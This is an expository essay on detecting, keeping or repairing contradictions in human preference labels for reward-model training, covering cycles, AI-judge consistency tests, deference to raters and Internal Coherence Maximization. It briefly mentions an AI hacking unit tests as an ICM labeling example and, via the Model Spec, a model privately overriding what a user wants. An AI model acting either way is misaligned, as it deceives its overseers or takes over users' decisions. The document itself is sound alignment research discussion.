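Looking for preference cycles avoids most of these difficulties. Comparisons need no translation, and the only background rules are transitivity and the rule that two answers cannot each be better than the other. The developer can draw an arrow from each preferred answer to the one it beat. The comparisons conflict if some path of arrows leads back to its starting point, and a computer can check this in time proportional to the number of answers and arrows. With the two rules fixed, the comparisons in any loop that visits no answer twice form a minimal conflicting set.

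Developers also have a practical reason to look for cycles, because a reward model's scores cannot reproduce them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle (a cycle in majority preferences). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a series of reward models, describes a data pipeline that checks for cycles. Where a cycle contradicts a reward model built on human-verified examples, the pipeline corrects the comparisons or gives them less weight. The whole pipeline reached 93% agreement with human judgments on objective cases, compared with 81% for human annotation alone, but this doesn't show how much the cycle check contributed.

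### Splitting comparisons into a ranking and a remainder

A search for cycles does not measure how far the comparisons as a whole are from a consistent ranking. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, measure this by splitting the comparisons into two parts. Let Y_ij be how strongly the rater prefers answer i to answer j, and let w_ij be the number of times the two were compared. The method finds the scores s that minimize

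Σ w_ij (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)²

The score differences form a consistent ranking, and the cyclic remainder is the part of the rater's preferences that those differences don't reproduce. For example, if a rater prefers A to B by 3 points, B to C by 2, and C to A by 1, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

| Comparison | Rater's strength | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
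| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The best-fitting scores tie B and C and put A one point above them. After subtracting the differences between these scores, what remains is a cycle in which each answer beats the next by 2. The squares of the rater's preference strengths add up to 14, and the cycle accounts for 12 of that, so these comparisons are weak evidence of which answer is best.

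Jiang and colleagues split the remainder further into cycles among three answers and longer cycles. If most of the inconsistency is in the cycles of three, the ranking may still be reliable for answers that are far apart. In their example, food lovers can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Longer cycles matter when some comparisons are missing, because six answers can form a loop even if no three of them do. If the rater has compared every pair and the preference strengths add up within every group of three, they also add up around every longer cycle.

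The calculation is an ordinary least-squares regression, which takes little compute, whereas finding the ranking that reverses the fewest comparisons, the Kemeny ranking, is NP-hard. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar split in preference models for language model training. It notes that some earlier models could represent cycles, but only by comparing answers in pairs, so the computation grew with the square of the number of answers.

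Consistent comparisons can also leave a remainder. If a rater records every preference as 1 point, then preferring A to B, B to C and A to C is consistent, but the first two preferences add up to 2 points and the third is only 1. With such data, the sum around a group of three is 1 or −1 if the comparisons are consistent, and 3 or −3 if they form a cycle.

The method also misses every conflict that depends on what the answers contain. The running example has one comparison, X over Y. Scoring X one point above Y fits it exactly, so the remainder is zero. The same happens with judgments about different items. Suppose a rater prefers the answer with a warning when the question is about aspirin, but the one without when it is about ibuprofen. The two comparisons share no answers, so they cannot form a cycle. They conflict only if the rater also accepts a rule that the two cases deserve the same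 treatment, and the regression cannot represent such a rule.

### False conflicts

Once the data include rules and descriptions, the procedure can report contradictions that do not exist. Some come from bad translation. If X includes "ask your pharmacist about bleeding", a translator has to decide whether that states the risk. Others may arise because a rule has unspoken limits. A rater who endorses warnings "other things being equal" does not contradict that rule by choosing X because it is much clearer. Including a rule that the rater rejects also creates a false conflict.

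Even if an AI model translates descriptions fairly accurately, most of the reported conflicts can be false when real ones are rare. Suppose a rule applies to 1,000 comparisons and the rater breaks it in 20 of them. In 5% of cases, the model mixes up which answer leaves out the risk. The procedure finds 19 of the 20 real conflicts but also reports 49 false ones from the other 980 comparisons, so 72% of its reports are wrong. Someone would have to check each premise before acting on a report.

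Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, show that the same raters can look consistent or inconsistent depending on how the qualities they care about are measured. They studied 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset who had said how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them, and had then rated AI answers. When the researchers measured these qualities from features of the text, people who cared more about a quality did not give higher ratings to answers that had more of it. But people did favor models that seemed strong on the qualities they cared about when the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer.

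### Consistency tests on AI judges

Most published measurements concern AI models that compare answers in place of human raters. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, defined three tests:

- Transitivity: draw random sets of answers and count the share whose comparisons contain no cycle.
- Order: swap the positions of the two answers and count how often the judge still picks the same one.
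- Negation: ask which answer is worse instead of better and count how often the choice reverses.

They applied the tests to ten models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives some of the results for judging which of two summaries was more coherent. Its transitivity results are for sets of five summaries.

| Model | Transitivity | Order | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.1% | 59.9% | 51.2% |
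| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 76.1% | 48.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Deepseek-chat-v2 | 93.1% | 72.8% | 84.9% |

A judge that chose at random for each of the ten pairs in a set of five would avoid a cycle about 12% of the time, so these transitivity scores are far above chance. But a high score doesn't guarantee good judgment. If the answers always appeared in the same order, a judge that always picked the one shown first would never produce a cycle, but it would fail the order test every time.

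Asking the models to reason before answering made all ten less transitive on this task. Deepseek-chat-v2's transitivity fell from 93.1% to 79.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning led the models to apply different standards to different pairs.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested newer judges on long answers to questions. GPT-4o's preferences formed a cycle in 4.7% of sets of three answers, Llama-4-Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash's in 15.3%. Random choices would form cycles in 25%. The dataset also contains 1.3 million human preferences, but many of these come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. It counts one post as preferred to another if it appeared later and still received a higher score. This relation is transitive by definition, so those labels cannot contain a cycle, whatever the individual voters thought.

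Cycles might be only random error around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this by asking seven models about the same pairs many times. If random error were the only cause, a judge who picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every task, the models broke this condition more than random error could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. A human rater could produce cycles in the same way, by putting safety first in some comparisons and clarity first in others.

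Inconsistency in a trained reward model is also weak evidence that its raters were inconsistent. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward Inconsistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave reward models pairs of similarly worded instructions that called for different answers. The models were far worse than people at matching the answers to the instructions, so some of the inconsistency must come from training.

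### Measurements of human raters

Liu and colleagues also checked a dataset of human comparisons of summaries and found no cycle in 98.4% of sets of five. The data were sparse, with about six comparisons per case, and a cycle can appear only if someone has made every comparison in it. The figure also combines judgments from different annotators, so it does not show how consistent any one of them was.

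Random error alone could produce many more cycles in denser data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants should use what they remember about users, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better".

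These figures allow a rough estimate of how often random error alone would produce cycles. Suppose a rater has a consistent ranking but departs from it in each comparison with probability p. Two attempts at the same comparison then disagree with probability 2p(1−p), and the comparisons among three answers form a cycle with probability p(1−p). The cycle rate is half the disagreement rate, or about 13% for strong preferences and 21% for slight ones. The true rates would probably be lower, since people make fewer mistakes about answers that are far apart. Still, a developer who found cycles in a tenth of such sets of three answers would have no reason to suspect anything beyond random error.

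Repeated questions help separate random error from hidden contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

One of the researchers' tests on the harm ratings in PluriHarms comes close to checking a background rule. They chose three pairs of requests they considered equivalent and four in which they considered one request clearly more harmful. On the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. On the other four, 7.9% of 392 pairs of ratings scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher. These raters contradicted themselves only if they agreed with the researchers about which requests were equivalent or more harmful.

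Ghafouri and colleagues are better known for finding that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variation in a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variation expected in a random selection of that person's scores. This ratio measures unevenness rather than logical contradiction. A rater who gives 5 to a question about finding a colleague's birthday and 95 to one about installing spyware may be perfectly consistent, despite the uneven scores. Giving both questions 60 would make the scores even, but it would contradict any rule the rater holds that spyware is worse.

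The 18.6% figure also comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared the majority verdicts with those from the full pool. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine these two counts, since 28 prompts would be 18.6% of about 150. If so, using only the more consistent half changed roughly 11% of verdicts.

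### Rules against cases

No published study appears to have counted how often raters' comparisons contradict rules that the same raters accept. The closest study, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025), compared human labels with 21 written principles, such as rejecting cruelty and respecting human rights. GPT-4o judged which of two answers better followed each principle. When at least one principle favored one answer and none favored the other, the human label went against the principles 28.9% of the time in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 14.4% of the time in Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

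These rates don't measure hidden contradiction, because the researchers supplied the principles and the raters never said whether they accepted them. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some of the principles, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even deciding whether an answer rejects cruelty takes judgment. Two other AI models, asked only which answer they preferred, went against the same principles in 9.3% and 15.6% of the HH-RLHF pairs. This suggests that some of the human disagreements were also reasonable differences of opinion or errors by GPT-4o.

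Chen and colleagues had statements and ratings from the same people, but the statements expressed priorities, which are weaker than rules. Someone who says that factuality matters a great deal can prefer a slightly less factual but much more helpful answer without contradicting themselves. To count contradictions directly, researchers would need raters to accept a rule with its exceptions spelled out, confirm which answers it covers, and compare those answers on another day. Raters would then repeat all three judgments so that the researchers could set aside conflicts caused by random error.

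## Keeping the judgments as stated

A developer who finds a contradiction can still train on the rater's comparisons as they are. Developers who never search for contradictions do this by default. The effect on the reward model depends on how much of the contradiction reaches the training data.

### What standard training does with a contradiction

Suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the data contain one label for each pair. The Bradley-Terry penalty for a label depends on the chosen answer's lead, meaning its score minus the rejected answer's score. The three leads in a cycle add up to zero, so the model can raise one only by lowering another. As a lead falls below zero, its penalty grows faster than the penalty shrinks for a lead rising above zero. The total penalty is therefore smallest when every lead is zero. A, B and C then have equal scores, and the model gives each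 answer a 50% chance of being preferred in any comparison.

More labels of the same kind don't help. A rater who gives the same three answers a hundred times has definite opinions, but gets the same fitted scores as a rater who has none and splits evenly on every pair.

A contradiction between a rule and a comparison turns out differently. Take four pairs of answers in which exactly one answer states a serious risk. The rater picks that answer in three pairs, but in the fourth prefers X, which omits the risk, to Y, which states it. Suppose the reward model can see only one feature and gives an answer w points for stating the risk. The total penalty is

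3 ln(1+exp(−w)) + ln(1+exp(w))

The total penalty is lowest at w = ln 3, or about 1.10, where the predicted probability matches the observed share of three in four. The model then predicts a 75% chance that the rater will pick the answer with the warning, and makes the same prediction for X and Y. The penalty is 0.29 for each of the three ordinary labels and 1.39 for the exception. The model cannot represent a reason for the exception, so it treats the exception as random error.

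Now suppose the model also scores clarity, X is two points clearer than Y, and the answers in each of the other three pairs are equally clear. If the model gives four points for a warning and four for each point of clarity, the chosen answer leads by four points in every pair, and the model predicts all four labels at 98%. The label that looked like noise is now strong evidence that two points of clarity outweigh a warning, and the model will apply this to answers the rater never saw. A reward model built from a language model can use far more than two features, so a developer can't easily tell whether it has treated a given exception as noise or as evidence of what the rater prefers.

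If nobody turned the rule into comparisons, a model that scores X four points above Y receives a penalty of only 0.02, and the conflict does not affect the loss. Testing the model on further comparisons from the same rater would not reveal the rule either.

The developer could add the rule by writing artificial pairs in which the answer with the warning wins. With n such pairs and one exception, the single-feature model learns a weight of ln n, which is 1.10 for three pairs and 3.40 for thirty. But the rater said only that they accept the rule, which doesn't determine n, so the developer decides how strongly the rule counts by choosing how many pairs to write.

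### Models that can represent a cycle

Some models keep a cycle instead of averaging it away. A general preference model gives each answer several numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, each answer has a position (x, y) on a plane, and the lead of answer i over answer j is

x_i y_j − y_i x_j

The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the lead into a probability. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2, each leads the next by about 3.46, and the model assigns each of the rater's three choices a probability of about 97%.

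Without a highest score, the developer needs another training goal for the AI system. A common choice is a mix of answers that no single answer beats more than half the time. For this cycle, the mix uses each answer a third of the time. Equal Bradley-Terry scores would also give the system no reason to favor one of the three, so it might behave much the same under either method. The main gain from keeping the judgments as stated is that the developer can still see that the rater had a firm view on each pair.

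A mixture of orderings keeps the consistent standards that might lie behind a cycle. Chawla and colleagues model each choice in two steps. The chooser first picks one of several orderings, where ordering k has probability π_k and its own set of scores θ. Then the chooser either picks at random, with probability α_k, or follows the Bradley-Terry formula with that ordering's scores. The probability of choosing i over j is

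Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1−α_k)/(1+exp(−(θ_ik−θ_jk)))]

For example, a rater might judge by safety, clarity or brevity, each a third of the time. From best to worst, the answers rank A, B, C on safety; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so each of these circular preferences appears about two-thirds of the time.

A single ordering can agree with at most two of three circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), so no mixture of orderings can give all three a probability above two-thirds. A mixture may therefore fit a rater who changes standards between comparisons, but modeling one who gives the same circular answers every time requires a general preference model.

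Chawla and colleagues estimated how many orderings are needed to describe the choices people and language models make in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, which are about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Their count equals 1 when a single ordering has all the weight. It was 2.57 for humans and ranged from 1.00 (Gemma 4 31B) to 4.89 (DeepSeek-R1 14B) for language models. The human choices were crowdsourced, so the multiple orderings may reflect disagreement between people rather than mixed standards within any one person.

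The orderings also need not represent values. When the language model OLMo 3 7B judged which of two US cities had more people, accounting for its judgments took 4.86 orderings. Only one order is correct, so at least some of those orderings must reflect mistakes. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings reliably but did worse with five, so the highest counts are the least certain.

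Neither kind of model helps with the running example, because its single comparison cannot form a cycle.

### The case for deference

One argument for keeping the judgments as stated is that it respects the rater. A developer who changes a rater's answer because software found a conflict replaces what the rater said with their own view of what the rater ought to think. This is worse if the rater never finds out.

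But the rater also stated the rule. A developer who trains on the comparison and ignores the rule chooses one of the rater's statements over another only because reward models take comparisons as input. Respect for the rater is a better reason to record all three judgments, or to ask the rater about them, than to train on the comparison alone.

A second argument for deference is that it avoids guessing at hidden values. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make, so anyone who corrects a judgment relies on a theory of human error that may be wrong. For example, a developer who believes that raters overlook missing warnings will also change the judgments of raters who noticed the omission and didn't mind.

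Standard training relies on a theory of error too. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues discuss its general form, Boltzmann rationality, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). In this model, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected value to them. If β is zero, the person chooses at random; the larger β is, the more reliably they choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that Boltzmann rationality leaves out systematic errors. They also warn that a model built from a list of known biases may omit important ones.

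Keeping a rater's judgments as stated also means assuming that the rater's errors are random. This assumption is simple and the same for every rater, so others can check it more easily than a developer's case-by-case corrections.

The comparison may also be better than the rule, because a case can have details that nobody had in mind when they wrote the rule. X might explain when to take the medicine so clearly that a confused patient is safer with X than with Y, despite the missing warning. A rater can respond to this without being able to put it into words. Training on the rule would then remove the better judgment.

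Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support part of this argument. They hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that some values may not fit on a common scale, and that a rational person's preferences need not fit a single utility function. These claims defend cycles better than they defend the running example, because the ornament buyer can hold all three circular preferences, but the rater's rule, description and comparison can't all be true.

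A rater who forgot about the omission would give the same label as one who had noticed something important about X. The developer could try to distinguish the two by asking for a reason. If the rater says that X is safer for confused patients, the developer has found an exception to the rule, whereas "I didn't notice" means the comparison was a lapse. The test is imperfect because some raters will invent a reason after the fact.

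Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, rather than with people's preferences as stated. They would let everyone affected negotiate those standards. On that view, an agreed rule about medical warnings could outweigh any one rater's comparison.

### The case against deference

Training can turn a slight tendency in the labels into a strong tendency in the AI system. Suppose all raters endorse the rule about risks but overlook omissions so often that the answer without the warning wins 55% of comparisons. The single-feature model then learns a weight of ln(45/55), or about −0.20, for stating the risk.

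Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the language model's starting behavior. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal trained system multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is 0.1, the odds of omitting the risk rise about 7.4 times. A system that began by omitting it half the time would then omit it 88% of the time, even though every rater would object to the rule behind that behavior.

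The same calculation shows when deference does little harm. If the answer with the warning wins 75% of comparisons, the weight is ln 3 and the odds of stating the risk rise by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. The contradictory quarter of the labels barely changes what the system does. Errors in different directions tend to cancel out, and the majority outweighs a minority of errors in one direction. Deference does the most damage when many raters miss the same implication in the same way.

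A defender of keeping the judgments as stated can reply that "every rater would object" is only a prediction. The raters might look at the omissions again and decide that they had overrated warnings. A developer who acts on the prediction without asking them has replaced their judgment with a forecast of it. This is a fair objection to correcting the raters in secret and a reason to ask them, but it doesn't make the 88% system any safer.

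A further problem is that the outcome depends on which questions the developer happened to ask. Take the rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and suppose the developer pays for only two of the three comparisons:

| Comparisons collected | Answer with the highest score |
|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A |
| B over C, C over A | B |
| C over A, A over B | C |

The rater's opinions are the same in every row. Asking all three questions doesn't remove the problem if some are asked more often than others. With three labels for A over B and one for each of the other pairs, the best-fitting scores rank A first, C second and B last. The model then gives a 65% chance that the rater prefers C to B, although the rater preferred B.

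Stated judgments also depend on how questions are worded and grouped. Tversky and Kahneman's respondents chose differently when they saw the two gambles as a single choice. Both sets of answers are stated judgments, so a developer who keeps judgments as stated still has to decide which version of the question to ask.

Every method depends on which comparisons someone chose to ask raters about, including methods that correct the raters' judgments afterward. A developer can reduce this dependence by asking about every pair equally often, but 100 responses already make 4,950 pairs. A general preference model also helps because it can fit each judgment without forcing all of them into one ranking, though it still has to estimate preferences for pairs that nobody compared.

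### When a developer may override a rater

How strong these arguments are depends on whether the rater is there to extend the designers' views, provide evidence or hold authority, the three roles Coyne describes.

Raters who extend the designers' views should answer as the designers would. Coyne treats InstructGPT as an example of this approach because OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences. OpenAI also screened applicants partly by their agreement with those researchers, with a flexible cutoff at 75%. Designers may overrule such raters freely, so designers who accept the rule about risks without exceptions can reverse the raters' comparison of X and Y.

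Raters who provide evidence give the designers a reason to change their own minds. Coyne gives the example of early work at Anthropic, which mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. If the evidence is about a fact, the designers may override a rater when they have better evidence. If it is about what a community believes, an inconsistent rater may be reporting those beliefs accurately, because a community can accept a strict rule about warnings and still like answers that break it. A developer who edited the raters' answers to make them consistent would then misreport the community's views.

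When raters have authority, designers have a reason to act on their judgments because of who the raters are, whether or not the judgments are correct. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority but a representative group can, and compares the group to a small legislature whose decisions bind the designers. The group's judgments about harm must still reflect a reasonable view of what harm is.

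Even a group with authority can make contradictory decisions, and the designers cannot carry out all of them. For example, a system cannot always state serious risks and also follow a ruling that favors X over Y. The designers would have to return the question to the group, or agree with it in advance on how to settle such conflicts.

Coyne recommends choosing a role for each task. The first two columns below follow Coyne's examples, and the third applies them to hidden contradictions.

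| Task | Rater's role | What a designer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an excited or neutral tone | Extending the designers' views | Settle the conflict directly |
| Checking a medication dosage | Evidence about a fact | Override the judgment that the facts contradict |
| Deciding whether repeating offensive song lyrics is offensive | Evidence about community views | Keep the conflict as part of the finding |
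| Deciding whether to take a stance on a disputed election | Authority | Ask the group to resolve it |

The running example contains more than one of these tasks. Whether X omits a known side effect is a question of fact, so the medicine's leaflet is grounds for overriding the rater's description, but it doesn't show how much clarity makes up for a missing warning. Coyne would collect separate labels for separate qualities, so overriding the description wouldn't change the rater's judgment of clarity. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy, clarity and warnings against one another. Coyne accepts that this is unresolved, and suggests asking again whether that decision calls for the designers' views, evidence or authority.

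Raters can provide evidence and hold authority at once, just as a jury's verdict can bind people both because juries tend to be right and because of how courts select them. But raters cannot hold authority while merely extending the designers' views, because authority requires independence from the designers. A company combines these incompatible roles if it advertises its raters as representatives of the public but deletes any comparison that breaks a company rule. Coyne warns that this could be "responsibility laundering", in which responsibility for harm appears to shift to the raters although the company keeps most of the control.

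### Instructions and values in OpenAI's Model Spec

AI systems face a similar choice when a user's instructions seem to conflict with what the user cares about. OpenAI addressed this choice in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, which it revised on October 29, 2026. It wrote in the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values.

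In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Model Spec criticizes models that follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval, because they fail in cases that people did not foresee. It also warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. OpenAI wants its model to consider how a user might respond if they noticed overlooked consequences or had a chance to think longer, and to raise these points when appropriate, for example when a user might later regret sending an angry email. But the model may only help the user reflect, and should not act as if the user had already reached the conclusion it predicts. OpenAI extends this approach to developers' instructions and to its own.

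Under the revised Model Spec, users can ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it expects them to like it (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

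The Model Spec covers how a model should treat the people who give it instructions, not how developers should process raters' labels. Applied to the running example, its approach suggests telling the rater that X omits the risk and asking whether the preference still stands. Reversing the label without asking would treat a prediction of the rater's decision as the decision itself.

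## Repairing judgments by logic and coherence

Showing a conflict to the rater takes the rater's time, and a developer with old data may be unable to reach them. Repair resolves the conflict by calculation instead. A developer can also calculate new comparisons that follow from the ones the rater made. Both methods use logic to produce training labels, so the labels are only as good as the rater's original judgments.

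### Filling in what follows

The simplest extension uses transitivity. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the developer adds A over C without asking. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, recommend a procedure that infers all such preferences after every comparison, so the rater never sees those pairs. Merge sort, a standard sorting method that relies on transitivity, ranks a hundred answers with at most 573 questions, instead of one for each of the 4,950 pairs.

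Rodemann and colleagues argue that people accept transitivity as a principle and break it mostly when they face many options in sequence. On this view, a preference cycle shows limited comprehension, and an AI system trained on it would copy the mistake instead of serving the person's interests.

But the procedure keeps the data consistent by skipping every question whose answer could reveal an inconsistency. If the rater would have preferred C to A, the data will still record a preference for A over C, and nobody will detect the discrepancy.

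Filling in implied comparisons can also multiply a single error. Suppose a rater has ranked five answers from A1 (best) to A5 and five others from B1 (best) to B5, then picks A5 over B1. By transitivity, every A answer beats every B answer, so one click labels 25 pairs. If the click was a slip and the B answers are all better, all 25 labels are wrong. If the rater had compared all 25 pairs directly, one wrong click would have stood out against 24 correct ones.

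Liu and colleagues propose collecting comparisons without removing the conflicts, estimating one coherent ranking from them, and only then generating further pairs from that ranking. Other comparisons can then outweigh a mistaken one. The method still assumes that a single ranking underlies the data. Chawla and colleagues found that when the language model gpt-oss-20b made moral choices, it departed from its overall ranking in whole blocks of items, a pattern that scattered mistakes would not produce. If a rater's preferences form cycles because the rater switches between standards, a single ranking misrepresents at least one of those standards.

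Background rules fill in far more missing labels than transitivity does. In the running example, the rule about risks and the description of X and Y yield the label "Y is better than X" even if the rater never compared the two. Given descriptions of 1,000 such pairs, the rule yields 1,000 labels from one question to the rater. If an AI model wrote the descriptions and mixed up the two answers in 5% of pairs, about 50 of those labels would be wrong. If the rule has an exception the rater never mentioned, every label that falls under the exception is wrong in the same direction, which does more damage than scattered errors.

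### The least costly change

When a rater has picked X over Y but their other judgments imply the opposite, the developer has to remove at least one judgment before adding any implied labels, because a contradictory set implies every possible label. In minimal-change repair, the developer gives each judgment a weight and removes the set with the lowest total weight that leaves the rest consistent. That set has to include at least one judgment from every minimal conflicting set, meaning a set of judgments that conflict but would be consistent if any one were removed.

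A natural weight for a judgment with probability p of being right is ln(p/(1−p)). If errors are independent, the repair that removes the least total weight is the most probable single explanation of the conflict. In the running example, suppose the rule and the description each have a 90% chance of being right and the comparison has an 80% chance. The rule and the description then each have a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and the comparison has a weight of ln 4, or 1.39, so the repair removes the comparison. The rule and the description still entail that Y is better, so a developer who also adds implied judgments to the data will train on the reversed pair.

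The result changes if the rater makes a second exception by picking the answer without a warning in another pair. Keeping the rule now means removing two comparisons, for a total of 2.77. Removing the rule gives a lower total, 2.20, so the developer removes the rule. By the same arithmetic, the developer would have to remove a rule that the rater followed in 980 comparisons and broke in 20. This makes sense for a strictly universal rule, which one real exception refutes, but most raters probably mean a rule that allows some exceptions.

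The developer could allow for that by entering the rule as 1,000 separate versions, one for each pair, each with a penalty of 2.20 for removing it. In each of the 20 conflicts, removing the comparison then carries the smallest penalty, so the rule survives for every pair. The rater's judgments are the same under both encodings, so the developer's choice of encoding decides whether the rater's principle or the rater's 20 preferences survive.

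Finding the lowest-weight set of judgments whose removal makes the rest consistent can take a great deal of computing. When all the judgments are comparisons of equal weight, this is the same as finding the Kemeny ranking, which is NP-hard. Pooling judgments from many raters also requires deciding whose to remove.

### Why long chains of inference are weak evidence

Logical closure treats a conclusion as just as certain as its premises. This is safe if the premises are certain, but raters' judgments are not. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in their new book, but also believes that at least one is false because readers found mistakes in their earlier books. Each belief is reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

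Suppose a book makes 300 independent statements, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all 300 are true is only about 5%. The author can stand by each statement while admitting that at least one is probably wrong, and so can a rater who has made 300 judgments of the same quality. The rater's judgments and the admission form a minimal conflicting set with 301 members. If each member is weighted by its log odds of being true, every judgment has a weight of 4.60 and the admission has a weight of 2.97. Minimal-change repair therefore deletes the admission, even though it has a 95% chance of being true.

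Makinson's tentative solution was that each belief can be rational even though the whole set is not. As he noted, this has the perhaps unwelcome consequence that the author must change some beliefs to have a rational set. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) also looked for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep an inconsistent set. The same article describes joining uncertain beliefs as "lossy", because some reliability is lost at each step. The philosopher Henry Kyburg had illustrated this with a lottery of a million tickets and one prize. It is reasonable to believe that each ticket will lose, but joining those beliefs gives the false conclusion that no ticket will win. Kyburg called the insistence on always joining beliefs "conjunctivitis".

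The loss matters when a developer uses an inference to overrule a direct judgment. In the running example, if errors are independent, the probability that the rule, the description and the comparison are all right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. The conflict rules out that case, and the remaining cases have a total probability of 0.352. They include every case where the comparison is wrong, which have a total probability of 0.2. Given the conflict, the probability that the comparison is wrong is therefore 0.2/0.352, or about 57%.

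The table repeats the calculation for arguments with different numbers of premises, each 90% reliable.

| Premises | Chance that all the premises are right, before the conflict appears | Chance that the comparison is wrong, given the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 71% |
| 2 | 81% | 57% |
| 3 | 73% | 48% |
| 5 | 59% | 38% |
| 10 | 35% | 28% |

With three premises, the comparison is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. As premises are added, the last column falls toward 20%, the comparison's ordinary error rate, so a conflict with a very long argument is hardly any evidence against the comparison. More reliable premises make a conflict much stronger evidence. If each were 99% reliable, it would take 29 of them before the comparison was more likely right than wrong.

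Minimal-change repair can go wrong here even when all the penalties for removing judgments are correct. With five premises, the most probable single explanation, at 22%, is that only the comparison is wrong, so the repair with the lowest total penalty removes the comparison. But the five explanations in which only one premise is wrong have a probability of about 10% each, and together they are more than twice as probable. The method therefore discards a comparison that has a 62% chance of being right. To decide whether to trust a comparison, a developer should add up the probabilities of all the explanations in which it is right instead of picking the likeliest explanation.

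The assumption of 80% reliability is plausible for random error. If errors are independent, the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies that individual comparisons were about 85% reliable for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones.

The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend, because a rater who skims X may get both the description and the comparison wrong. Raters may also be much less reliable than usual when an answer leaves something out, since omissions are easy to overlook. If such comparisons are right only 60% of the time, the figure for two premises rises from 57% to 78%. So a short argument can justify overruling a rater about something raters are known to overlook, but a long argument about an ordinary preference usually can't.

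### Internal Coherence Maximization

So far the developer has needed explicit rules and an estimate of how reliable each judgment is. A newer method relies instead on a language model's predictions about which judgments go together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It takes a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text, and a set of unlabeled statements such as "answer A is more helpful than answer B". It uses no human labels. It searches for the set of true/false labels with the highest score

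U = α × (mutual predictability) − (inconsistencies)

To measure mutual predictability, the program hides each label in turn, finds the probability the model gives it when shown all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Inconsistencies are pairs of labels that break a logical rule, and α sets the balance between mutual predictability and inconsistency.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests, and the reverse of each. A statement and its reverse cannot both be true. Among the labelings that follow this rule, the one that favors both honesty and correct code scores highest, because both labels fit the model's concept of harmlessness and each makes the other more probable.

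There are far too many possible labelings to check them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to an old one, and assign the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If this creates a logical conflict between two labels, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest U.
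4. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls by d, accept it with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks toward 0.01.

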